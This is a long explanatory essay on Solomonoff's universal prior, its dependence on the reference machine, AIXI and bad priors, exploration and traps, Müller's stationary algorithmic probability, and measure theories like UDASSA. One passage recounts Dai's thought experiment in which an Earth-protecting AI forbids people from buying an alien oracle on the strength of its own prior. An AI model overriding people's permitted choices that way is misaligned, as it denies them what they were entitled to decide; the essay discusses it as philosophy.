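On a real universal machine, some programs stop printing after x, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). Neth describes two options, which are to rescale the two numbers to remove the gap or to treat the gap as the probability that the string ends after x.

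The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A short loop prints the 9s, but a program for the random digits has to contain all of them. Since the shortest program contributes the most to M(x), they treat M(x) as roughly 2^−K(x). The match isn't exact, because other programs that print x also add to M(x).

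### The same prior as a mixture of hypotheses

A Bayesian would more naturally start with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every string. She would give each hypothesis h a weight w(h) and average their predictions:

ξ(x) = the sum, over all hypotheses h, of w(h) × h(x).

The universal prior includes every computable hypothesis and gives each hypothesis h the weight w(h) = 2^−K(h), where K(h) is the length of the shortest program that describes h.

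The invented machine already works this way. If coin flips supply the bits after the copying instruction, the output is a series of coin flips, so the instruction represents the hypothesis that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. That hypothesis has weight 2^−4 and gives ten 0s a probability of 2^−10. Multiplying the two gives 2^−14, the amount the 14-bit program contributed to the sum over programs.

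The general argument is similar. A universal machine fed with random bits first reads a description of some other machine, then runs that machine on the remaining bits. The other machine's output follows some probability distribution, which is a hypothesis. So M(x) is a sum over all machines, where each term is the probability of drawing the machine's description times the probability that the machine prints x. Every computable hypothesis is the output distribution of some machine, so it has a positive weight in the sum.

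Sterkenburg (2026) states in *Solomonoff Induction* that the two constructions produce the same class of priors. Choosing a reference machine therefore amounts to choosing the weights in the mixture. No program can list exactly the computable distributions, so the list of hypotheses must also include some that a program can only approximate from below.

Rathmanner and Hutter think this equivalence justifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. They start by treating all programs of the same length alike and end up favouring simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg is sceptical because input bits from a biased coin produce the same class of priors, and a program's weight then depends on more than its length. He also points out that the prior succeeds in the long run because it gives every computable hypothesis some positive weight. It would do so whichever hypotheses had the larger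 weights, so long-run success gives no particular support to simplicity.

### Changing the machine

Suppose we swap two program lengths on the invented machine, so that "ten 0s, then 1s" takes 5 bits and "0 forever" takes 12. After the same ten 0s, the next bit now has a 99.1% probability of being 1.

Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "All emeralds are grue" only in a language that has a basic word for green and has to define grue. Neth concludes that the universal prior gives no reason to expect a green emerald next, unless something favours one machine over another.

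The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can matter. Let U and V be two universal machines. Because U is universal, it can run an interpreter, a program of c bits that makes it behave exactly like V. If V prints x from a program of n bits, U prints x from the interpreter followed by that program, which takes c + n bits. So K(x) on U is at most c bits more than K(x) on V. An interpreter that makes V behave like U gives the reverse limit, so the two complexities never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter.

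The priors on U and V differ by at most a factor of 2^c for every string, however long. With probability 2^−c, the first c random bits on U's tape spell out the interpreter for V, and U then processes the remaining bits as V would. M(x) on U is therefore at least 2^−c times M(x) on V. The same argument with the machines exchanged gives the bound in the other direction.

If c is 100, the factor 2^c is about 1.3 × 10^30. Suppose a true hypothesis and a false rival have equal weights on U, but V gives the true hypothesis a weight 2^100 times lower than U does. Each observation that is twice as probable under the true hypothesis as under the rival doubles the odds in its favour. After 100 such observations, someone using V gives the two hypotheses even odds, and ten more take the odds to 1024 to 1. In the worst case, V also gives the rival a weight 2^100 times higher than U does, so reaching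 even odds takes 200 observations. If each observation favoured the true hypothesis by only 1.1 to 1, cancelling one factor of 2^100 would take 728 observations.

These numbers are small for such a large gap, but they count only observations to which the hypotheses assign different probabilities. "0 forever" and "ten 0s, then 1s" assign the same probability to the first ten bits, so those bits don't change the odds between them. If the switch came at the millionth bit, the first 999,999 bits would not help tell them apart.

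Neth also points out that any two universal priors give positive probability to the same events. By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, each prior therefore assigns probability 1 to the two sets of predictions converging in the long run. Probability 1 still allows exceptions, and Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these priors there are strings on which their predictions never converge.

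Once we fix two machines, their probabilities for any string differ by at most a factor of 2^c, however much data arrives. But c depends on the machines, so if we fix the string first, we can find two machines whose probabilities for it differ by any ratio we like.

### The total prediction error

Suppose a deterministic program of K bits generates an infinite sequence of bits. At each step, the universal prior gives the bit that actually comes next a probability that falls short of 1 by some amount. Over the whole sequence, these shortfalls add up to at most K × ln 2, or about 0.69 K.

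This is because the product of the probabilities that the prior gave to the actual bits is M of the whole string so far. That product is at least 2^−K, since the true program alone contributes that much. In logarithms, this means that the sum of −ln p over all steps is at most K × ln 2, where p is the probability given to the actual bit. Each shortfall, 1 − p, is at most −ln p, so the shortfalls also add up to at most K × ln 2.

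If K is 100, the total is at most 69.3, so the shortfalls must shrink towards zero. Changing to a machine with a 100-bit interpreter can raise K by at most 100, and so the bound by at most 69.3.

Rathmanner and Hutter also give Solomonoff's version for random processes. The expected sum of the squared differences between the prior's probabilities and the true ones is at most K × ln 2 plus a constant, where K is now the complexity of the true distribution. The data must come from a computable distribution, but the observations need not be independent, and the process may change over time.

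Sterkenburg gives a bound that holds for every sequence, so it needs no assumption about where the data come from. A predictor's loss at each step is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual bit, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1. The mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most −log₂ w, where w is that predictor's weight. For a computable predictor with weight 2^−100, this difference can therefore never be more than 100.

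All these bounds limit the total error, but not when the errors occur. In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, the universal prior gives a higher probability to a 0 after a run of 1,000,000 ones than after a run of 982,093, because a program that switches at 1,000,000 is shorter. Both probabilities are tiny, and the probabilities of a 0 add up to little over the whole sequence. But a decision-maker can lose more from one error than from a thousand others, and a limit on the total doesn't stop her from making that error on her next prediction.

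### Bigfoot in the next room

In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi considers objecting to a 50% chance of Bigfoot in the next room on the grounds that the universal prior would give a very different number, but that number depends on the choice of universal machine. On some machine, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door at this moment" is a very short program, because the programming language has Bigfoot next door built in. Someone using that machine could defend the 50%. The machines would agree after unlimited evidence, but that doesn't help Matolcsi, because he has to decide now whether to go next door.

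Suppose that adding Bigfoot to the laws of physics takes 60 extra bits on an ordinary machine. The odds against Bigfoot are then 2^60 to 1, or about 10^18 to 1. On the odd machine, adding Bigfoot takes no extra bits, so the odds are even. If the laws of physics alone take equally many bits on both machines, the ordinary machine needs an interpreter of at least 60 bits to run the odd machine's programs, because with a shorter one it could add Bigfoot in fewer than 60 extra bits. The invariance theorem therefore allows this disagreement.

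The empty rooms Matolcsi has seen don't change the odds, because the built-in hypothesis puts Bigfoot only in this room at this moment and agrees with ordinary physics about every earlier room. Opening the door would settle the matter, but he is deciding whether to open it.

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that the choice of machine can dictate predictions from a short string, but they reply that we rarely need to predict from a short string alone. We can place our background knowledge, perhaps all of science, before the new data and predict how the combined string continues. Or we can give the machine that knowledge as an extra input and measure the length of programs that can use it.

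Earlier data can help a lot in predicting a complicated image that repeats forever. If the image takes a million-bit program to describe, the original bound allows a total error of about a million. Once the image has appeared, a short instruction to copy it predicts everything that follows, so the bound on future errors is small.

Background knowledge corrects some biased machines. Suppose a machine gave a 60-bit advantage to the hypothesis that each room has a one-half chance of containing Bigfoot. Each empty room would count against this hypothesis by two to one, so 60 empty rooms would cancel the advantage. A lifetime of observations contains far more evidence than that.

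Background knowledge doesn't correct the machine that Matolcsi describes. He and his friend already have that knowledge, and the built-in hypothesis fits all of it. Rathmanner and Hutter note that an ideal agent that had used the prior from "birth" would already have its whole past in the string. A longer past also doesn't prevent someone from choosing a machine afterwards that treats the next room as an exception.

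Placing knowledge before the data thus removes the dependence on biases that past experience could have exposed, but not on biases about cases that have not come up yet. For those cases, we must still decide which machines to allow. A limit on interpreter length would exclude the Bigfoot machine, but we would first need a standard machine to measure length from, and whether any machine deserves that role is disputed.

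### Predictors that someone could run

Nobody can compute the universal prior, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print a given string, and no algorithm can determine this in every case. People usually approximate it instead, for instance by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that approximating the prior undermines the appeal to long-run convergence.

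His argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a string by always adding a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The string is computable, because we can run the predictor to find each bit, but the predictor never learns the pattern.

Every computable approximation therefore has a blind spot, a computable string to which it gives probability zero. Two approximations can have different blind spots, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies to them. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something to which another gives zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence.

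A defender of the universal prior can thus answer the complaint about reference machines by appealing to convergence, or the complaint about computability by appealing to approximations, but convergence may not hold for the approximations. If we allowed only approximations that miss the same patterns, they would converge, but we would be excluding some computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was meant to avoid. Neth's argument shows only that agreement is not guaranteed, so two particular approximations may still agree about everything we ever observe.

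### The aliens' halting oracle

The universal prior also gives no weight to any world whose observations follow a rule that no program can compute or suitably approximate. Leike explains that a hypothesis that starts with zero weight stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule can only multiply its weight. Rathmanner and Hutter think that little is lost, since every physical system we know of is computable if we allow a source of random bits. Sterkenburg replies that this is still an assumption about nature and is hard to evaluate.

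Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, tests the assumption with a story. Aliens tell us that some laws of physics are not computable, and offer to sell us black boxes that solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for all programs. The aliens give us a free sample that answers one question an hour, but we may not open it. Our scientists test it in every way they can and find no mistakes.

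In Dai's thought experiment, aliens offer a box for sale, and many people are ready to buy one. An AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Because it uses a universal prior, it gives zero probability to the existence of a device that does what the aliens claim, and concludes that the sample has been right by chance. Dai thinks most of us would eventually believe the aliens, so the universal prior does not fully capture how we learn from experience.

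The AI is probably wrong to put the answers down to chance, even by the standards of its own prior. Scientists can test the box only on programs whose behaviour they can establish independently. On one computable hypothesis, the box's answers are coin flips, but every later check matches them. Each match doubles the odds of this hypothesis against one on which the checks are separate coin flips. An agent with a universal prior could therefore come to rely on the box wherever someone can check the answer later. Sterkenburg's bound on total loss also holds for data that no program could generate, so even in the aliens' world no computable predictor could have a much lower total loss than the universal prior.

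The difficulty remains for answers that nobody can check. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, and the box reports that it will run forever. If the report is true, running the program will never confirm it. A buyer loses little by ruling out oracles if she only wants to predict her own observations. But if she wants to know whether the conjecture is true, she has to consider whether the box really is an oracle, and a universal prior rules that out before she has seen any evidence.

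A comment under *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* argues that a good formal version of Occam's razor should give reasonable weight to any string with a short description, even if no program can compute the string. For example, "the answers of a halting oracle" is a short English description of a string that no program can compute.

Dai points out that the problem recurs if the reference machine is given a halting oracle. The more powerful machine has a halting problem of its own, and the new prior gives zero weight to any device that solves it. He had also proposed measuring complexity by the shortest description in the language of set theory, which can describe far more than any of these machines can compute. But a device that could decide the truth of every statement in set theory would have no finite description in that language, so it would also get zero weight. Dai left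 open whether induction resists formalisation, whether someone will find a better formalism, or whether our intuition about such devices is mistaken.

These repairs fall outside the invariance theorem, which compares machines that can interpret each other. An ordinary universal machine cannot interpret a machine with a halting oracle, so no finite c limits the difference between their priors. An agent using the weaker machine gives zero weight to some worlds to which an agent using the stronger machine gives positive weight, and no amount of shared evidence will change that.

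## Does the reference machine matter for action, and can one machine be singled out?

An observer who only predicts sees the next bit whatever she predicted, so she keeps seeing any evidence against her prior. An agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior leads it to avoid an action, it may never find out that the prior was wrong about that action. A poor choice of reference machine can therefore affect what the agent does for as long as it exists.

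### An ideal agent with a universal prior

In 2000 Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent called AIXI, which uses Solomonoff's prior and maximises expected utility. On each turn the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything the agent has done and seen so far. It resembles a possible world with the agent's choices left open.

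AIXI's prior covers all computable environments and gives each environment e the weight w(e) = 2^−K(e). A policy says which action to take after every possible history. The value of a policy p in e, written V(p, e), is the average reward that p can expect there, with later rewards counting for less. AIXI follows the policy that maximises

the sum, over all environments e, of w(e) × V(p, e).

This is the calculation from the umbrella case, with environments as the states and rewards as the utilities. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, because it receives them, but it isn't guaranteed to learn what rewards it would have received for other actions.

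Suppose a walker always goes home by a path worth 0.4 a day to her. She has never tried a second path, which she thinks is worth 1 a day with probability 0.01 and 0 with probability 0.99. If she can return to the old path after one bad walk, trying the second path loses her 0.4 once with probability 0.99 and gains her 0.6 a day with probability 0.01. If later rewards are not discounted, trying it is worthwhile when she has more than 66 days ahead of her.

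But suppose she thinks a bad second path would trap her, so that every later day would be worth 0 as well. Trying the second path then has an expected value of 0.01 a day, compared with 0.4 for the old path. By her own weights she is right to stay on the old path, and nothing she sees there changes her opinion of the other one. Ten years later she still thinks the second path is 99% likely to be a trap, even if it is the better way home.

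### The dogmatic prior and the indifference prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that some reference machines put AIXI in the walker's position. For any policy that a program can carry out, such as always taking the old path, they construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever does anything else, it goes to what they call hell, where its reward is 0 forever.

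The dogmatic prior gives this threatening environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. Every computable environment still has positive weight, so this is a universal prior too. While the agent obeys, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture assign the same probability to everything it sees, so the ratio of their weights stays at 1 to ε. If ε is 0.01, for example, the weights are about 0.99 and 0.0099 after we scale them to sum to 1.

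Disobeying earns nothing in the threatening environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its expected reward is at most 0.0099. The expected reward for obeying is whatever the ordinary mixture predicts for the policy. AIXI obeys if that is more than 0.01, and deviates only if it expects almost no reward from the policy.

Suppose AIXI's task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and the policy gets only every third bit right. An average reward of 1/3 is enough to keep AIXI following the policy, so it does worse than it would by flipping a coin. If the task is to choose between slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any machine that pays something.

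Other Bayesian agents have the same weakness if their environments can react to their actions and we can reweight their priors freely. Leike and Hutter mention one exception, a class of environments in which the agent can always return to any earlier situation. If the agent also looks further ahead as time passes, its policy becomes as good as the best one. Similarly, the walker who could return to the old path would have tried the second path.

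The indifference prior makes every policy optimal for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose for simplicity that there are two actions, left and right. The reference machine first reads m random bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 0, the environment receives the action that the agent chose, and if it is 1, the environment receives the opposite action. Whatever the agent chooses, the environment is equally likely to receive left or right, so both choices have the same expected reward. Working out earlier bits doesn't help the agent, because each step uses a new one. AIXI's behaviour therefore depends entirely on how its designers break ties.

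Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and it makes AIXI indifferent only for the lifetime it was built for. If we lengthened the agent's lifetime but kept the same machine, the agent's actions could matter again.

### Intelligence scores that reverse

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence, defined as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To score an agent, they multiply its value in each environment by that environment's weight and add the results. AIXI maximises this sum, so it has the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the test.

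If AIXI and the test that scores it use different reference machines, AIXI can score near the bottom. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. Consider an environment where going left first gives a reward of 0 forever and any other first action gives a reward of 1 forever. A new test gives this environment a weight of 0.99 and the old mixture a weight of 0.01. AIXI scores at most 0.01 on this test, while every policy that doesn't start by going left scores at least 0.99.

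We can also keep the test fixed and change the agent. Some computable policies score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. An AIXI agent whose prior is dogmatic about such a policy will copy it until the remaining rewards are too heavily discounted to matter, and will score almost as badly. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, also scores almost as high as possible on some reference machine.

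These results show what can happen when a test is designed to favor a particular outcome. They don't show that two sensible machines would rank agents very differently. But they do mean that a high score is informative only if we have a reason to accept the reference machine used to calculate it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although they allow that it could still serve as a gold standard.

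### Why every policy is undominated

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it. This result doesn't depend on the reference machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal.

No rival policy dominates ours. Consider a history after which the two policies first choose different actions. We can construct an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes our policy's action and 0 forever if it does anything else. A short program can store the history and the one action, so the environment is computable even if our policy isn't. Our policy does better than the rival in this environment.

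The raincoat dominated the broken umbrella earlier because we considered only two kinds of world, rainy and dry. If every computable environment counts, some environment rewards carrying a broken umbrella. The rule against dominated policies then excludes nothing, so any reason to choose one policy over another has to come from the weights.

Leike and Hutter show that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior. Telling such an agent to maximise expected reward under a universal prior therefore gives it no guidance until we have chosen the reference machine.

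### What more exploration can repair

AIXI explores only when its prior makes exploration look worthwhile. One remedy is Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013), which adds extra periods of exploration to a Bayesian agent. With BayesExp, unlike AIXI, the average gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best available shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine the prior came from.

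Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933, is another way to explore. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, then updates its weights and draws again. Leike proves that the value of the agent's policy converges to that of the best policy.

The walker with the second path would act on the hopeful hypothesis in about one draw in a hundred, and if the path was good, she would soon know. An agent with the dogmatic prior would draw from the ordinary mixture about as often. It would eventually disobey, and if it then received any reward above zero, the weight of the threatening environment would drop to zero.

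This is a problem if the second path really is a trap. The walker's weights don't change while she stays on the old path, so each draw has the same 1% chance of sending her down the other one. She has a 63% chance of entering the trap within 100 draws and a 99.3% chance within 500. Once she is inside, no policy can earn anything, so hers counts as optimal.

Leike and Hutter object that an agent can satisfy long-run guarantees by entering a trap where the best policy is easy to find, because these guarantees compare the agent with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. They add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, will probably lose a great deal of reward or be extremely dangerous.

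Leike obtains a better guarantee for environments in which the agent can recover from its mistakes. Thompson sampling's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, then grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero. If mistakes can be permanent, the agent can't make up for a bad prior by trying everything. It must use its weights alone to decide which actions are too dangerous to try even once.

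### Short interpreters and small languages

Most people would reject the dogmatic machine as contrived, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it without already assuming a standard of simplicity.

One proposal is to accept only machines that an ordinary reference machine can run with a short interpreter. The aim is to exclude machines with very short programs for strange and complicated environments. We could also require a short interpreter in the other direction, so that the accepted machine can easily run the ordinary one. Leike and Hutter work out how long the interpreters for their two bad machines need to be:

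| Bad machine | To run it on the ordinary machine, describe | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on it |
|---|---|---|
| indifference prior | the ordinary machine and the lifetime m | m |
| dogmatic prior | the ordinary machine, the policy and ε | about log₂(1/ε) |

The requirement in the second direction excludes the indifference prior for an agent with a long life, because m is then large. The requirement in the first direction excludes dogmatic priors about complicated policies. Neither requirement excludes a dogmatic prior about doing nothing, because that policy is easy to describe. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary one using fewer than ten extra bits, much less than the length of an interpreter between real programming languages.

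As with the Bigfoot machine, we would need a standard machine to measure from. If we started from a dogmatic one, machines similar to it would pass the test, so Leike and Hutter object that the proposal only moves the choice to a different machine.

Another idea is to use the smallest possible language, which leaves little room to build in anything strange. A popular candidate is John Tromp's binary lambda calculus. Lambda calculus, a notation for functions that dates from the 1930s, has only three constructions: referring to an input, defining a function of an input, and applying one function to another. Tromp writes a function definition as 00 and an application as 01. A reference to the most recent input is 10, a reference to the one before it is 110, and so on. An interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, takes only a little over 200 bits.

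Even a language this small contains arbitrary choices. The function that takes two inputs and returns the second is 000010, which is six bits, while the function that returns the first is 0000110, which is seven. A prior based on this language gives the six-bit program twice the weight of the seven-bit one, just because Tromp uses shorter codes for more recent inputs. Numbering the inputs from the other end would reverse the weights.

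There are other very small languages, such as combinatory logic, which needs only two basic functions and no variables. To decide which language is smallest, we have to decide what to count. The length of a language's rules depends on the language in which we write them. The length of an interpreter for a language, written in that language, doesn't settle the question either, because we could make it one word long in any language, however odd, by adding an instruction that means "interpret what follows".

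Someone who favours small languages can reply that these differences hardly matter, because small languages can interpret one another with short programs and none of them has Bigfoot built in. This is a good reply when the only goal is prediction and there is plenty of data. It is less reassuring for an agent near a possible trap, since the dogmatic machine needed fewer than ten bits to run the ordinary one.

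### Machines that emulate one another

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller tries to avoid choosing a single machine by deriving weights for all of them from how easily they emulate one another. He begins with a string of a million random bits. On an ordinary machine, no short program is likely to print it, so its probability is about 2^−1,000,000. He then defines a bad machine that prints this string if its input is 0, and runs the ordinary machine on the rest of the input if the first bit is 1. The bad machine is universal, but it gives the string a probability of more than 1/2.

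We can distinguish the two machines without calling either of them simple. The bad machine needs only one extra bit to emulate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate the bad one. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally hard to emulate.

Müller turned this into a random walk. After reading one bit, a universal machine treats the rest of its input as some machine would, possibly a different one. For example, after reading a 1, the bad machine behaves as the ordinary machine. We keep feeding in random bits, avoiding any that would lead to a non-universal machine. The walk moves from machine to machine, and should seldom reach the ones that are hard to emulate.

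If the share of time the walk spends at each machine settled to a fixed positive value, wherever the walk began, these shares, called a stationary distribution, would be natural weights for the machines. The probability of a string would then be the weighted average of its probabilities on all machines.

Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists on the set of all universal machines. He constructs an endless sequence of machines in which the first reads one bit, the second two, the third three, and so on. If a machine reads only 0s, it becomes an ordinary machine. Otherwise it becomes the next machine in the sequence. The chances of moving on are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, so the chance of moving on at every step is their product, about 0.289.

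A walk that reaches the first machine therefore has at least a 28.9% chance of following the sequence forever. Since every universal machine can emulate every other, the walk can reach this sequence from anywhere. In the long run, the share of time the walk spends at any particular machine falls to zero. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus, because each machine in it mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

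We could try leaving out the machines that cause the trouble. Müller describes a smaller, still infinite set of machines, all of which reset to one chosen machine whenever a chosen string appears in their input. The walk keeps returning to the chosen machine, so the shares converge. But the shares depend on which machine and string we chose.

His second proof shows why no better choice of set would solve the problem. If we rename the outputs of all machines by some computable rule, such as swapping 0s and 1s, any machine that could emulate another can still do so with the same input. So if the weights depend only on emulation, a machine and its renamed version must have the same weight, and a string must be as probable as its renamed version.

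Some computable renaming turns a million 0s into any given string of a million random bits, so the two strings would have to be equally probable. Renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others, and all of them would need the same probability, which could only be zero. Wei Dai made the same objection to giving infinitely many worlds equal weight. A smaller set of machines can avoid the contradiction, but there is equally good reason to call its renamed version the natural set.

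In Müller's example, we must write the state of a gas as a string before we can measure its complexity. We could list the positions of the particles before their velocities or the other way round, and the choice can change the complexity. He thinks every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face this ambiguity and fail.

The proof covers methods that treat all computable renamings alike. Someone could avoid its conclusion by insisting that a million 0s really is simpler than a million random bits, and that renamings which hide this are bad. That seems right, but the method was supposed to justify that judgement.

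Later work has mostly left the choice open. Müller's *Law without law* (2017), which applies algorithmic probability to physics, fixes an arbitrary universal machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that are part of the universe they predict. These agents also start from a Solomonoff prior, which favours universes that contain similar agents because such agents can share part of their description. The choice of reference machine affects how many bits this saves, and therefore how strongly an agent expects others to resemble it.

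### The principle of indifference

The difficulty is older than computers. The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them, but its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities, as the lottery with the two cases "I win" and "I do not win" showed.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a well-known example about a factory that makes cubes. Suppose we know only that the cubes' sides are between 0 and 1 metre long. If we spread probability evenly over lengths, the chance that a cube's sides are shorter than half a metre is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over volumes, the chance is 1/8, because a cube with half-metre sides has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic metre. Both calculations treat the possibilities for the same cubes evenly.

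A universal prior limits this disagreement. A machine with lengths built in and one with volumes built in can interpret each other using a short program for cubes and cube roots. If that program took 20 bits, their weights for any hypothesis would differ by a factor of at most about a million. That limit is loose for someone who has to act before seeing many cubes.

The universal prior also uses the principle of indifference. It treats all strings of input bits of a given length as equally likely, and the reference machine determines which hypothesis each string stands for. Choosing a machine therefore means choosing how to divide up the cases. Indifference over the bits does not determine that choice, just as indifference about the size of a cube does not determine whether to spread probability evenly over its side length or its volume.

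### Grue and bleen

Goodman's puzzle about emeralds raises the same problem for simplicity. "Grue" means green if someone has already observed the object and blue otherwise, while "bleen" means blue if someone has already observed it and green otherwise. Goodman pointed out that the definitions also work in reverse. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention observation to define "green", as grue if someone has already observed the object and bleen otherwise.

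Goodman's own solution was to prefer "entrenched" words, meaning those that people have already used in many successful predictions. This favours "green", and it may describe how people reason. But it relies on a record of past predictions, and an agent choosing a prior doesn't have one yet.

Another solution, and David Lewis defended a view like this, is to say that some properties are more natural than others, whatever language anyone speaks. If this is right, one machine could be better than its rivals because its basic operations match the natural properties. We would still need to find out which properties are natural. Physics is the obvious place to look, but physicists reached their conclusions by induction, so they were already treating some hypotheses as simpler than others.

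### Sterkenburg's and Neth's verdicts

Tom Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that the universal prior fails to justify Occam's razor. In his view, the prior's supposed preference for simplicity is really an assumption of effectiveness, roughly that the data follow a pattern some program can capture. A reference machine with Bigfoot built in satisfies this assumption as well as any other.

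Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal prediction*, also denies that the prior provides a universal method of prediction, and finds the idea of simplicity as compressibility itself problematic. In a 2026 chapter, he presents Solomonoff's approach as an attempt to meet two requirements about computability. Roughly, a universal predictor should do as well as any computable predictor in the long run, and should itself be computable in some suitable sense. Putnam's construction shows that no fully computable predictor meets both requirements.

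Solomonoff's approach relaxes the second requirement. We can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x. The total never falls, so no step takes us further from M(x). But a prediction is a ratio, such as M(x0)/M(x), and it can move in either direction because both of its parts rise as we find more programs. As Neth explains, a procedure can converge to the right prediction, but it isn't guaranteed to get closer at each step. Leike shows that no procedure converges to AIXI's behaviour even in this weaker sense, although procedures do exist for agents whose expected reward is almost as high.

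Neth objects that two computable approximations of the universal prior may never agree. A defender of the prior could reply that the approximations are only tools for reporting her probabilities, and that her real prior is the uncomputable one. Neth responds that it is unclear what would make this true of her. A physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior. If so, even if we found a natural reference machine, we would still have to choose how to approximate its prior.

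Neth thinks this is a problem only for people who want a prior free of substantive assumptions. Savage, for instance, regarded probabilities as personal and was not troubled that honest people who communicate freely might still disagree. Communication at least gives those people the same evidence, whereas two agents who act on different priors may not share evidence, because each sees only the results of its own choices.

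## Could some worlds be more real than others?

A prior would not be arbitrary if it had something to match. On the measure view, it should weight each world by that world's share of reality, also called its measure or "reality fluid".

If ten worlds were equally real and nine of them were rainy, someone who knew only that she lived in one of the ten could expect rain with probability 0.9. With infinitely many worlds, she couldn't find the probability by counting and would need a measure instead.

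### Why expect an orderly world?

The physicist Max Tegmark proposes in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) that every mathematical structure exists physically, and that our universe is one of them. He defines a structure as a set of abstract objects with precise relations between them, such as the whole numbers with addition. His proposal is meant to answer a question John Wheeler used to ask, which was why, if we found equations that described our universe perfectly, those equations would hold and not others. Tegmark's answer is that our equations are not special, because all the other structures exist too.

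Don Page objects in *Predictions and Tests of Multiverse Theories* that mathematical structures can contradict one another, so they cannot all exist. Tegmark replies that structures aren't statements, so they can't contradict one another. One structure contains spacetime and another doesn't, just as one town has a river and another doesn't. He also denies that everything imaginable exists, since much of what people imagine has no exact mathematical definition.

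Still, so much exists on this view that it is hard to say what anyone should expect to see next. Nelson (2007), in *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?*, describes three universes that each fit everything anyone had observed by the time of writing, October 2007. One obeys the known laws of particle physics until 1 November and then switches to completely different laws. Another keeps the same laws throughout. The third is a uniform gas in which a chance fluctuation has briefly produced surroundings like ours. We are sure that we live in the universe with steady laws, but we can't justify this by counting people, because each universe contains infinitely many.

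Infinite totals cause trouble for decisions too. In *On infinite ethics*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a world with infinitely many people at welfare +2 and infinitely many at −1. If we add up their welfare in the order +2, −1, +2, −1, the total grows without limit. If we take three people at −1 after each person at +2, it falls without limit, although the people are the same. Weights that sum to 1 would remove the problem, because the weighted total is finite and doesn't depend on the order as long as welfare is bounded.

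Tegmark calls finding such weights the measure problem, and notes that it is unsolved even for ordinary cosmology, where physicists must compare infinite volumes of space. In *Shut up and calculate* (2007), he predicts that we should find ourselves in a typical universe, and suggests checking whether ours has typical amounts of dark matter, dark energy and neutrinos. But an amount that is typical by one measure can be rare by another, so we can't test his theory this way without knowing which measure to use.

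### Weighing moments by their programs

The most definite answer uses Solomonoff's universal prior as the measure. Finney (2005) sets out this theory in *UD + ASSA*. It is now known as UDASSA, which stands for "universal distribution" (another name for the universal prior) and "absolute self-selection assumption". In *Summary of UDASSA*, he traces the ideas to Dai, Tegmark and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, among others.

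The theory gives every pattern of information a measure, which is higher when shorter programs can print it. The patterns that matter most here are observer-moments, stretches of someone's experience too short to contain a noticeable change. Under the self-selection assumption, an observer should treat her present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, weighted by measure. Finney admits that this seems to allow for being a table or the number 3, and restricts the assumption to patterns about as complex as we are.

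Finney expects a two-part program for a moment of experience to be much shorter than one that spells the experience out bit by bit. One part runs a universe, and the other, a locator, finds the observer in it and prints her experience. This can save bits because a whole is often simpler to describe than one of its parts. In Tegmark's example, a tiny program lists all the whole numbers, while a typical large number takes many bits to write down.

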